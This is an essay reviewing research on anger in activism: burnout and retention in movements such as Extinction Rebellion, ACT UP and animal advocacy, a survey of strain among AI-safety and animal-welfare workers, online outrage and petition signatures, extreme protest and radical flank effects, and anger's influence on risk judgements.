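People who burn out or leave campaigns mostly blame overwork, guilt, quarrels with other activists and doubts about whether the work achieves anything. They seldom blame their anger at the injustice itself, and activists who are still campaigning often say that anger keeps them going. But researchers have rarely measured how angry people were when they joined and then checked who was still campaigning years later. So anger's effect on how long people stay is much less certain than its link with willingness to protest.

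### What activists say about burning out

Burnout differs from losing interest. In *Nobody's Paying Me to Cry* (2019), Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising describe activists who had meant to stay but had to cut back or quit because of stress.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. For *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015), Chen and Gorski interviewed 22 American activists from a wide range of movements. They used grounded theory, building their categories from what the activists said instead of testing a list of suspected causes. One interviewee described a "culture of martyrdom", in which activists sacrifice their own health for the cause. Others described bullying and infighting, and some activists of colour said that racism within the movement had hastened their burnout. George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among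 activists* (2016) gives the number of activists as 30 and reports that 77% attributed illnesses to burnout. Two blamed the stress of activism for their cancer, though an interview can't establish what caused it.

In a culture of martyrdom, exhausted people feel guilty about resting. The Society Pages reports that activists in a companion study of education campaigns felt guilty even about mentioning burnout. Nah's *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism* describes similar guilt among human rights activists, some of whose leaders worried that admitting their own fears would demobilise the movement. Members of such groups may not tell anyone they are exhausted until they leave.

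For the 2019 study, Gorski and his colleagues interviewed 17 American animal rights activists, both paid staff and volunteers. They sorted the causes of burnout into the activists' own motives and psychology, the culture of their organisations, and infighting and marginalisation. Rogers (2020), in *No One's Paying Me To Cry*, gives guilt and dismay at the slow pace of change as examples of the psychological causes. Simpson (2019) reports in *Study Shows Racism and Sexism Contribute to Animal Activist "Burnout"* that racist and sexist treatment by other activists also contributed.

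Both studies asked people to explain their own burnout. They can't show whether activists who stayed well felt less guilty or had kinder colleagues.

*Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues, 2025) makes a more useful comparison, using interviews with 13 current and 13 former members of the Swedish branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that uses nonviolent lawbreaking such as road blockades. Current members had been active for 2.5 years on average. Former members had stayed for 1.4 years and had been gone for about two years.

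Some former members had never found a role in the group, and some felt out of place among older activists. Others left over conflicts, including one who felt harassed. The group had no formal leaders, but a few people often made the decisions, which frustrated others. Several people had stopped believing that the protests would grow or change policy. People also left because they were exhausted, sometimes from the activism and sometimes from illness in the family, pressure at work or the pandemic. Anger at politicians or polluters was not among the reasons for leaving, although the interviewers had asked about emotions.

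Current members had doubts about their impact too, but they thought about success differently. Some counted smaller gains, such as recruiting people who had never protested before. Others expected the struggle to last decades, which gave them a reason to take breaks. Some felt morally obliged to act whatever the result. Members began meetings by each saying how they were, which made it easier to admit to being overworked and to refuse tasks.

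This view of success may help people stay in a campaign that isn't working. Eklöf and colleagues cite earlier research warning that this view can lead to stagnation, and note that sceptics who leave to try other tactics may help the wider movement. Three of the former members were still working on climate change through party politics or journalism. The researchers also warn that people may remember their departure in a flattering way, and that interviews can't show which cause mattered most.

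### Whether anger is a hidden cause

Anger could still lie behind some of the causes that people do name. Suppose an animal group has spent two years calling supermarket executives liars and cowards. When a staff member suggests giving one chain more time, her colleagues may call her the same things. If she left, she would probably tell an interviewer about infighting rather than anger at supermarkets. None of the three studies tested whether angrier groups quarrel more, so this is only a possibility.

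People may also fail to recognise their own anger. The charity worker who went to the "radical honesty" weekend had mostly felt suppressed anger as anxiety, so might well have told a researcher that anxiety was the problem.

The claim that anger sustains people also comes from interviews. For the master's thesis *Be a Dreamer*, Dobbie (2026) interviewed ten progressive activists aged 18 to 35 in Alberta, a Canadian province with a long conservative tradition. Nine named anger as an important emotion in their work. One of them, a therapist called Sam, described it as "a life-giving force" because it makes people want to do something. Rebecca, who campaigns for queer rights, said that anger drove her too, but that she also had to imagine the better world she was working for. A third activist thought anger fed hope but had watched many friends sink from anger into despair.

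Dobbie admits to having come to expect anger by the sixth interview, in which the one exception talked mostly about practical resources and empathy. A bigger problem is that all ten interviewees were still active. If anger exhausted half of a movement's recruits and energised the rest, a study of those who remained would include only the people whom anger had energised.

A better study would ask perhaps 1,000 new volunteers how angry they were, repeat the question every few months and record who left. Eklöf and colleagues mention a study that did follow activists over time. People were more likely to continue if they thought success was close and if the work hadn't exhausted them. This supports what former members of Extinction Rebellion said about doubt and exhaustion, but doesn't settle whether anger keeps activists going or wears them out.

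### A survey of people working on catastrophic risk and animal welfare

Work on AI risk or factory farming may bring extra strain, because the possible harm is enormous and success is hard to see. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar problems. He discussed the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good (Rodriguez, 2026). The host put the number of respondents at about 80. Greenberg said it ranged from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out.

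Difficulty switching off from work was the most common problem, at 68%, while 59% had experienced burnout and 56% reported guilt. About half (52%) said these problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of them. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were under strain but still able to work.

Anger isn't among the common problems Greenberg describes. That is only weak evidence that anger was rare, because respondents chose from a list of problems his team wrote.

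Respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years, so the survey provides little evidence about people who have campaigned for decades. The figures may be too high if people who were struggling were more willing to answer, or too low because people who had already left due to burnout were probably missing.

People who discussed the results online disagreed about whether working on human extinction had caused the problems. Some pointed out that young academics report similar ones. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work. In a study of 302 Australian PhD students, 42% often felt like impostors, compared with 60% in Greenberg's survey. Long hours, insecure jobs and competition for status could explain much of the distress in both groups.

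Others replied that academia is notorious for bad pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety is fairly well funded. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy, the subject itself may be adding to the strain. The sceptics answered that many jobs in AI safety are insecure too. Research fellowships were projected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026, many of them part-time or lasting only a few months. Organisations devoted to AI safety had the equivalent of only about 1,100 full-time jobs, according to a 2025 estimate.

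These surveys asked different questions of different people, so comparing them can't settle the argument. But the answer affects what an employer should do, because teaching staff to feel less afraid of extinction won't help much if three-month contracts are wearing them out.

Greenberg is more concerned about guilt and fear than about anger. He borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, between "dirty fuel", such as harsh self-criticism, and "clean fuel", such as excitement about doing more good. He accepts that dirty fuel often works, but thinks the psychological harm it does can make it unsustainable. His argument resembles Soares's case against guilt, though Greenberg recommends trying other motives on small tasks first rather than giving up the old one all at once.

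It is unclear whether anger counts as dirty fuel, since an activist who is angry with a meat company may be quite kind to herself. Greenberg also describes a thought experiment by the psychologist David Burns, in which people imagine a dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion. Rodriguez said she would turn her fear down a long way, but not to zero. An angry campaigner could try the same exercise, and might choose a high setting for the week of a protest and a much lower one for the rest of the year.

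Working on a frightening problem can also make people feel better. Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about it. Faunalytics' *The State Of Animal Advocacy In The U.S. & Canada* found that most animal advocates were satisfied with most aspects of their work. But about one in five paid advocates and one in ten volunteers in a Faunalytics survey believed they had experienced secondary stress or trauma, meaning distress from exposure to others' suffering.

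### Training in compassion

Vinding prefers compassion partly because of experiments in training it, the best known of which are by the neuroscientists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* summarises one in which 25 women took a one-day, six-hour course in empathy and then another in compassion. The researchers also encouraged them to practise at home. Another 28 women took two matching courses in memory skills. While the women watched videos, the researchers measured their feelings and brain activity.

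After the empathy course, the women felt more empathy and more negative emotion as they watched. After the compassion course, they felt more positive emotion, and the rise in negative emotion shrank. Empathy training increased activity in the anterior insula and anterior midcingulate cortex, brain areas that also respond to a person's own pain. Compassion training increased activity in other areas, including the ventral striatum, which helps process rewards.

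If the same is true of advocates, someone who has to watch footage of a screaming pig could learn to respond with warmth and a wish to help, and feel less overwhelmed. But the study has several weaknesses:

- The researchers didn't assign the women to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.
- All the participants were healthy women, mostly in their twenties, and none had any experience of meditation. Animal advocates who have watched such footage for years may respond differently.
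- Compassion training always came second. The study can't show what it would do for people who hadn't just taken a course in empathy.
- The amount of practice had no relation to any of the results, which is a little surprising if the practice helped to cause them.
- Feeling better during a short video is a long way from staying in a campaign for ten years.

*Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* provides some evidence from a randomised trial that people can learn compassion. People who trained with an app became more compassionate towards others by about 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations. An improvement of 0.3 would move an average person from ahead of 50% of the group to ahead of about 62%, which is a small but useful gain if it lasts.

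These experiments compare compassion with shared pain, not with anger. A campaigner could complete the training, feel calmer around suffering animals and still be furious with the company that keeps them. The results therefore give advocates a reason to train compassion, but not to give up anger.

### Shocking images

Footage that distresses established activists may also have brought many of them into the movement. The sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen use the term "moral shock" for images or information disturbing enough to move a stranger to join. In *Shocked or Satiated?*, Wrenn (2023) explains that animal groups rely on moral shocks partly because they recruit less successfully through friends, families and churches than many other movements do. Some researchers think activists also need repeated shocks to stay committed.

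To test this idea, Wrenn interviewed 25 animal activists by email in 2021. They had been active for 13 years on average, and all but three said they could not avoid shocking images. Most still tried to avoid them or see fewer of them. Eleven avoided them completely, including four who had once sought them out. Only two deliberately looked at them to stay motivated, and both were among the youngest interviewed. Fifteen activists described some kind of distress, and nine used a form of the word "trauma".

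For at least two animal activists, sustained outrage stopped being useful. One said that after first learning how people treat animals, she "used to gorge on" images of it and was angry most of the time. Two decades later, having seen little improvement, she said she had often felt helpless. The other said the images caused hatred, panic and helplessness, which made it hard to think about which tactics worked.

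The study doesn't show that shocking images drive people out of the movement, because none of the participants had left it. Wrenn also found most of them through her own Twitter account, so many probably knew her work. Avoiding the images may have helped these activists stay, or people who stay may not need them. The images cause grief and horror as well as anger, and an interview about footage can't separate the effects of these emotions.

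Still, a group can use such footage to recruit strangers without making its own members watch it. One person could check a new video from a pig farm and write a description for everyone else. Some of the activists Wrenn studied already did something similar, watching only what they needed to learn about a practice and otherwise reading about it.

### Anger and despair in ACT UP

The usefulness of anger can also change over the life of a whole movement. Wrenn cites *Moving Politics* (2009), the sociologist Deborah Gould's book about ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, which activists founded in New York in 1987. Gould later belonged to its Chicago branch.

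In the first years of the AIDS epidemic, lesbian and gay communities mostly responded by caring for the sick, mourning the dead and lobbying the government. Gould argues that shame and fear of rejection made it hard to express anger openly. In 1986, the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy, while thousands of gay men were dying and the government was doing little about it. Many people took the ruling as proof that the state didn't value their lives, and their grief increasingly turned into anger.

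ACT UP gave them ways to act on that anger. Its members blocked streets, lay down in public as if dead and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. They also joked, fell in love and looked after one another, so anger was not the only thing that kept them together.

By the early 1990s, ACT UP's members had been burying their friends for years, and promising treatments had disappointed them. Gould argues that despair spread and the group had no good way of dealing with it. ACT UP had encouraged people to turn grief into anger and action, so those who despaired often felt alone or ashamed, and many withdrew. Bitter disputes about priorities, race and gender also damaged trust. By the time effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, many branches had shrunk or closed.

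On Gould's account, anger helped ACT UP's members through several terrible years, but the group allowed only anger and hope, which left them alone with their despair. Rounds like Extinction Rebellion's, in which members said how they were, might have helped them. But Gould's history can't show how much of ACT UP's decline came from hidden despair and how much from deaths, disputes and exhaustion. ACT UP is also only one movement, and many of its members were fighting for their own lives. Animal advocates rarely lose friends to the harm they oppose, though they may despair at how little changes.

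### Recruiting more people or keeping them longer

A campaign may have to choose between a method that recruits many people and one that keeps them longer. In an invented example, two campaigns each recruit once. Campaign A shows shocking footage in shopping streets and gains 200 members, but loses 40% of its remaining members each year. Campaign B recruits through friends and regular meetings, and gains only 100 members but loses 15% a year. No study shows that either method produces these numbers.

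The table compares each campaign's active members in a given year and its total person-years of work by the end of that year. One person-year is one member's work for one year.

| Year | A: active members | B: active members | A: total person-years | B: total person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 85 | 320 | 185 |
| 3 | 72 | 72 | 392 | 257 |
| 4 | 43 | 61 | 435 | 319 |
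| 6 | 16 | 44 | 477 | 415 |
| 8 | 6 | 32 | 492 | 485 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 495 | 512 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 500 | 641 |

After two years the campaigns are almost exactly the same size, and from then on B has more active members. But A has already done far more work by then, and B's total doesn't pass A's until the ninth year.

If parliament will vote on banning cages in three years, A is better because it provides about 50% more work before the vote. If the campaign will take twenty years, B is better because it provides 28% more. So two people could agree completely about what anger does to activists and still choose different methods. In AI safety, for example, a person who expects a catastrophe within five years has a reason to choose A, and one who expects the danger to last for thirty has a reason to choose B.

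When B overtakes A depends on when people leave. The table assumes everyone stays until the end of the year. If people left steadily throughout the year, A would lose work sooner and B would overtake it in the sixth year. If both campaigns recruited the same number of people again every year, the last two columns would show their active membership, so B would become the larger campaign in the ninth year.

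The example also treats every year of work as equally valuable. That may be fair for handing out leaflets, but negotiating with a supermarket takes experience. If we count only work done after a member's first two years, A will eventually provide 180 person-years and B 482.

A may not have to change how it recruits, though. Over the long run, a campaign's total is its yearly number of recruits divided by the share who leave each year, which gives 500 for A and 667 for B. If A reduced its yearly losses from 40% to 30%, it would also reach 667, and it would keep its early lead. Based on the interviews, it might try to do this by giving newcomers a clear role, dealing with conflicts early, talking openly about whether the work is succeeding, and letting people rest without guilt.

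Real campaigns would need their own figures. The former Extinction Rebellion members whom Eklöf and colleagues interviewed had stayed for 1.4 years on average, but the study included equal numbers of current and former members, so it can't show what share leaves each year. A campaign could find out by recording how each person joined, such as through a shocking video or a friend's invitation, and checking a year later who is still active.

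## How expressed outrage affects people outside a movement

Outraged posts spread further on social media than calmer ones, but the petitions they promote don't get more signatures. Readers also tend to overestimate how angry the people writing them are. Extreme street protests usually reduce public support for the protesters, although they can make moderate groups in the same movement slightly more popular. But the experiments on street protest varied what protesters did, not how angry they sounded, so they are weaker evidence about outrage than people often assume.

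### From outrage to shares to signatures

In *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) studied 24,785 petitions on Change.org. They searched X (formerly Twitter) as far back as 2006 and collected 1,286,442 English-language posts that linked to these petitions. A machine-learning program trained on human judgements scored each post for moral outrage. Other tools scored words about acting and reaching goals, words such as "we" and "us" that suggest a shared identity, and words about kindness and care. The researchers averaged each petition's scores and compared them with its likes, reposts and signatures.

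The table shows how engagement differed when a petition's posts contained one standard deviation more of each kind of language. A standard deviation is a typical amount of variation between petitions.

| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | +7% | +10% | No difference |
| Action and goals | −1%, not significant | −3% | +12% |
| Shared identity | +1%, not significant | +3% | +10% |
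| Kindness and care | +1%, not significant | +2%, not significant | +16% |

The result for outrage is puzzling, because petitions with more reposts did get more signatures. Leach and colleagues explored it by separating the link that runs through reposts from the direct link between outrage and signatures. Their analysis works as follows:

1. Petitions promoted with more outrage got more reposts.
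2. Petitions with more reposts got more signatures, presumably because more people saw them. Through sharing, outrage was therefore linked to more signatures (a coefficient of 1.03, where 1 means no link).
3. Among petitions that people had shared equally often, those promoted with more outrage got fewer signatures (a coefficient of 0.98).
4. The gain and the loss almost cancelled out.

Suppose 10,000 people see a calm post about caged hens and 2% of them sign a petition, which makes 200 signatures. An angry post might reach 12,500 people but persuade only 1.6% of them to sign, which also makes 200.

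Leach suggested that one reason for the loss may be that condemning an injustice is so satisfying that people feel less need to do anything else (Dolan, 2025, *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*). Someone who reposts a petition with a furious comment, for example, may feel that they have done their part. The data can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the people who reposted a petition also signed it.

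The results could also occur if outrage put nobody off. A petition can spread because its posts are angry or because many people already care about its cause. If an angry petition and a calm one have the same number of reposts, the calm one probably had the more popular cause, which alone could bring it more signatures. The results changed little when the researchers accounted for the petitions' descriptions, but a description doesn't fully show how popular a cause is.

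The lack of any overall link is therefore more trustworthy than the small negative one, though it still comes from correlational data on a single platform. A campaigner who wants signatures has more reason to write about what readers can achieve together than to sound angrier. She could do both in one post by condemning the supermarket's broken promise and then asking readers to help make the company keep it. Leach told Dolan he wouldn't want readers to conclude that people should stop expressing outrage.

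Most campaigns also want to make their readers angry, and there is little research on whether they can. *Rage donations and mobilization* (Chapman, 2022) mentions one study in which advertisements against child abuse encouraged people to help, partly by arousing emotions such as anger. It also mentions a study of Twitter activity about Black Lives Matter, in which images generally helped get people involved, but images that evoked anger did not.

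### The exchange over online outrage

In *The Upside of Outrage* (2018), the psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the harm outrage does and too little to its role in collective action. *Psychologists claim outrage is getting a bad rap* (Singal, 2018) quotes some of their evidence. In two experiments about an ongoing conflict, outrage predicted more support for nonviolent peacemaking. In other research, women who read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs became angrier, and their anger predicted whether they took part in action for equal pay. Spring also thinks outrage informs people who aren't yet involved. According to Penn State, where she and Cameron worked, she said anger can signal that one's peers consider something unjust.

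In *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, Brady and Crockett accepted that outrage can motivate people, but argued that on social media it does more harm than good. Besides discussing how outrage affects angry people's judgement, they made two points about its effects on everyone else.

The first was that online outrage is a poor signal because expressing it takes so little effort. If people express outrage about everything, nobody can tell which problems most need attention. When Brady and Crockett were writing, 245 migrant children were still separated from their parents in the United States, while many people were outraged that President Trump had called a woman "Horseface" in a tweet.

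They also argued that outrage can drive people out of public debate, citing a survey in which 27% of American adults had refrained from posting something after witnessing online harassment, and 13% had left social media. Women and racial minorities are frequent targets, so the outrage that remains visible may come disproportionately from privileged people.

Spring's *Scientific American* article *Can Outrage Be a Good Thing?* also discusses who gets to speak. She points out that members of a majority group who are accused of prejudice often treat the accuser's anger as worse than the prejudice. She thinks researchers should ask when outrage leads to activism and when it leads to aggression, instead of whether it is good or bad. The three psychologists' 2019 reply to Brady and Crockett is titled *Asking Different Questions about Outrage*.

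The two sides were partly talking about different people. Spring and her colleagues relied mainly on studies of those who felt outraged, while Brady and Crockett were more concerned with what happens when millions of people express outrage in the same place. Both could be right, since anger might lead a woman to join a campaign for equal pay even if her angry post about it goes unnoticed among thousands of posts about a politician's insult.

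Brady and Crockett said researchers needed to check whether people who express outrage online go on to act offline. The petition study is a step towards this, and its results support Brady and Crockett's doubts more than Spring's hopes. But signing an online petition takes a minute, so the study can't show whether outraged posts bring people to meetings or marches.

### Why a movement can look angrier than it is

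Social media rewards people for expressing outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When someone received twice as many likes and shares as usual for an outraged tweet, they expressed about 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small, but a popular account can easily receive ten times its usual response.

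People also copy those around them. Users whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics. They changed how much outrage they expressed less in response to likes and shares, perhaps because they had already learned from their newsfeeds what other people approved of.

To test cause and effect, the researchers ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets. For one group, three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, while for the other all were neutral. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. Most participants' first choice matched the main tone of the feed they had seen. In the first experiment, where outrage earned more likes, both groups chose it more often as they went on.

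These results concern what people post, not what they feel. A campaign's social media manager could learn to write angrily without becoming angrier, just by watching which posts do well. Together with the petition study, these results suggest that judging posts by likes and shares may gradually lead a campaign to use angrier language that brings no more signatures.

Readers tend to overestimate the outrage behind political tweets. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) contacted people shortly after they had tweeted about American politics and asked how they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how the writers had felt. The study included 333 writers and 650 readers (Dolan 2023, *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*). On average, readers thought the writers had been more outraged than the writers reported,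 but they didn't overestimate happiness in the same way. The error was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

Some writers may have understated their anger to a researcher or exaggerated it in their tweets. Brady told Dolan that exaggeration probably couldn't explain the whole gap, but that the study wasn't designed to separate the writers' motives from the readers' mistakes.

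In further experiments, the researchers showed people different newsfeeds. Some people saw tweets whose outrage readers tend to overestimate, and they thought the whole network was angrier, more extreme and more hostile to the other side than the other participants did. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), people based their impression on just a few especially outraged tweets. If the same is true of campaigns, a few furious members could determine how outsiders see a large group.

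The finding that people overestimate moral outrage in online social networks is one of the better-checked in the field. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalysed the data and found that an error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies. The effects remained after he corrected it. The reanalysis makes it less likely that the finding results from a mistake in the analysis, but it doesn't show whether a new sample would give the same results.

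Even justified anger can backfire when too many people express it at once. The Psychologist describes seven studies in which Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed 3,406 people offensive posts, such as a selfie taken at a concentration camp. As the number of angry replies grew, observers found it more normal to condemn the offender, but they also thought the outrage excessive and felt more sympathy for the offender, even though each reply might have seemed reasonable on its own. If a campaign asks 5,000 supporters to condemn one supermarket manager, some onlookers will probably take the manager's side, even if every message is polite.

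### Extreme protest and the activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested how people respond to extreme protest, defined as protest that observers consider harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. It reported six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to the website Psyciencia. Participants read about movements for causes such as animal rights and abortion restrictions, in which protesters used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

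In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protesters were more extreme. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less. The later experiments suggested that people felt less emotional connection to the protesters because they considered the extreme actions immoral, and that they then identified less with the movement and supported it less.

Extreme actions that lose popular support can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. A blocked motorway, for example, is more likely to make the evening news than a quiet meeting in a library. Many activists don't seem to see this conflict. *The Activist's Dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a pilot survey of 121 activists, of whom all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. They tended to believe that it would increase popular support.

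The damage to the cause is less certain than the damage to the protesters. *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action* (Reimer, Branković and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment in which White Americans who saw pictures of destructive Black Lives Matter protests were, on average, no less supportive of systemic change than those who saw pictures of peaceful ones.

James Ozden, who studies protest movements, raises another objection, which *Feinberg et al., 2020* summarises. Everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, but in the real world extreme protest usually gets far more coverage than moderate protest. It could therefore do more good overall even if it persuades a smaller share of those who hear about it.

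This objection depends on whether extreme protest persuades a smaller share of the people it reaches or turns people against the movement. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2% of them, or 2,000 people. A blockade that reaches 2 million and wins over 0.5% gains 10,000 supporters. But if the blockade drives away 0.5% of the people it reaches, the movement loses 10,000 supporters. Comparing extreme protest with moderate protest can't distinguish these cases, because extreme protest could be less persuasive in both. Researchers also need to know what people would have thought if they had heard of no protest.

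### What radicals do for moderates

A movement usually contains several groups, so people might turn against the protesters who block roads without turning against everyone who shares their cause. A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by the behaviour of its radicals. A blockade might make a group that only lobbies politicians look guilty by association, or it might make the group look reasonable by comparison.

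*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group whose aims were either moderate (to improve conditions on factory farms and reduce meat-eating) or radical (to end all use of animals). Its tactics also varied. Some participants read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it had blocked traffic and poured animal blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and that some members had advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations.

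The second experiment was similar but was about climate change. Its radicals damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table compares average support when the first group used moderate tactics with average support when it used radical ones.

| What people were asked to support | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
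| The first group | Moderate 3.94, radical 2.99 | Lower when radical |
| The second, moderate group | Moderate 5.01, radical 5.25 | Moderate 69.3, radical 73.2 |
| The wider cause | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them and increased support for the moderate group. The moderates' gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, enough to lift an average person's support above that of about 56% of participants. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

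Radical aims didn't have the same effect as radical tactics. A group that wanted to end all use of animals was much less popular than one with moderate aims (2.53 versus 4.46), but its aims made no clear difference to support for the second group. Simpson and colleagues think the tactics helped the second group through contrast, because people who had read about the blood and entrails saw that group as less radical and identified with it more. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly.

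Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. If months had passed, people might have remembered only that animal activists pour blood on trucks. Opponents of a movement can also blur this distinction by telling the public that its radicals and moderates are one group.

Every participant in the experiments read about a moderate group after reading about either a radical group or another moderate one. The results show that a moderate group does slightly better beside radicals than beside other moderates. They are also of limited use to anyone deciding whether to start a radical group, because they don't show how the moderate group would do alone.

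It is also unclear why the wider cause lost support in five of Feinberg's six experiments but in neither of these. Reading about a peaceful group afterwards may have restored that support, but neither set of experiments tested this. If so, radical protest would be riskier in a movement whose moderates get no press coverage.

Some evidence from a real protest is consistent with the experiments. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protest. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group. But a United Nations climate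 conference overlapped with the protest, so people who followed the climate news that week may have had other reasons to support Friends of the Earth.

Campaigners on AI risk have also used the radical flank argument. Before relying on it, any movement should check that it has a moderate group the public has heard of, since otherwise nobody benefits from the contrast with the radicals.

### Separating angry tone from disruptive tactics

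Expressing anger is different from causing disruption, since protesters can block a road in silence and a person can write a furious email without disrupting anyone's day. People often treat research on disruption as if it were research on anger, partly because researchers group the two together. Stanford Graduate School of Business, for example, lists inflammatory rhetoric alongside threats of violence and major disruption as extreme behaviour that people tend to consider immoral.

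Someone who reads that activists threw stones at cars will probably imagine angry activists. If she then supports them less, she may be objecting to the danger, the damage or the anger. A better test, which none of the experiments above ran, would show each person one of four videos: a silent blockade, a shouting blockade, a silent march or a shouting march.

The petition study, the research on overestimated outrage and the pile-on studies are all about words, so their findings don't depend on disruption. They support the fairly modest conclusions that angry language spreads, that readers exaggerate the anger behind it, and that a crowd of angry people can create sympathy for their target. The drop in support for extreme protesters and the small gain for moderates are findings about tactics, although imagined anger may have contributed to both. These experiments don't support the popular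 claim that angry protest turns the public against a cause, because they didn't test it.

Stanford Graduate School of Business points out that civil rights protesters were highly disruptive in their day and still won popular support. Nonviolent movements teach their members to stay calm, which may have helped the public accept the disruption, or the injustice may have been so plain that the protesters' tone mattered little. Willer and his colleagues suggest that protesters who block a road hold up signs explaining why their cause is urgent, so that drivers are less likely to think them immoral even though the blockade is just as disruptive.

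### Four audiences

People can be more accepting of extreme protest when they sympathise with its cause. Reimer and colleagues asked 2,776 people to judge the same controversial protest actions on behalf of different causes. Progressives found the actions more acceptable when they agreed with the cause. Conservatives were somewhat more accepting of protests for restricting abortion than of protests against restricting it, but they judged protests for and against cutting police funding equally unacceptable.

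But protesters can lose support even among people who share their views. Conservatives in Feinberg's experiments became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who stopped cars on their way to a rally. People can accept a tactic without wanting to support the group that uses it. For example, a vegan may think that blocking a slaughterhouse gate is acceptable and still prefer to join a group that doesn't do it.

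Undecided people probably know the least about a movement, so a few angry posts or one blockade can make up most of what they have heard. The contrast between radical and moderate groups could also affect them most, if they hear about a moderate group soon afterwards. A charity therefore has a reason to have a spokesperson ready on the day of another group's blockade.

Protesters can win concessions from opponents who dislike them. Reimer and colleagues describe research by Shuman and others, who found that disruptive but nonviolent action was better than conventional or violent action at winning concessions from the people most resistant to change. For example, a landlord who has ignored polite letters for a year may repair the boiler once his tenants occupy his office, even if he thinks worse of them for it.

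Decision makers often respond to something more specific than public opinion. *Tweeting for the Cause* (2021) describes a British petition system in which a petition with 10,000 signatures received a government response, and one with 100,000 became eligible for consideration for a debate in Parliament. Reposts didn't count toward either threshold, so under these rules an outraged post that spread widely but persuaded nobody new to sign would not help a petition with 9,000 signatures.

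The best approach also depends on what a decision maker can lose. A supermarket loses money when protesters block its depot, even if the public dislikes them, so it may give in. A member of parliament who needs votes has less reason to give in, and may even gain by opposing protesters whom most voters dislike. A campaign to stop one chain from buying eggs from caged hens could therefore use tactics that risk public dislike, which would be unwise in a campaign for a national ban.

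## Whether anger leads to wrong targets and harmful tactics

Psychologists' experiments suggest that anger can make people more hopeful about uncertain outcomes and more willing to take risks, a milder problem than the deafness to reason that Seneca attributed to it. The effects vary, though, and angry people don't underestimate every danger. A bigger problem may be that anger draws campaigners to harms with an obvious culprit, which are not always the worst ones. As for tactics, researchers have linked violence and support for it more to contempt than to anger, though many people feel both.

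### Anger and the judgement of risk

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, predicted that fear and anger, though both unpleasant, would have opposite effects on how pessimistic people are about the future. They thought that anger brings a sense of certainty and control, that fear brings the reverse, and that people carry this outlook into later judgements, even about unrelated matters.

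In their first experiment, students reported how prone they were to fear and anger, then considered two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, but students more prone to fear leaned towards the certain option, while those more prone to anger leaned towards the gamble.

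In the second experiment, people estimated their chances of various good and bad events later in life. Fearful people were pessimistic, while angry people were optimistic, and their estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. In the third, this difference was larger for ambiguous events, where it was unclear how certain or controllable the outcome was. In the fourth, Lerner and Keltner made people angry or afraid and found the same pattern.

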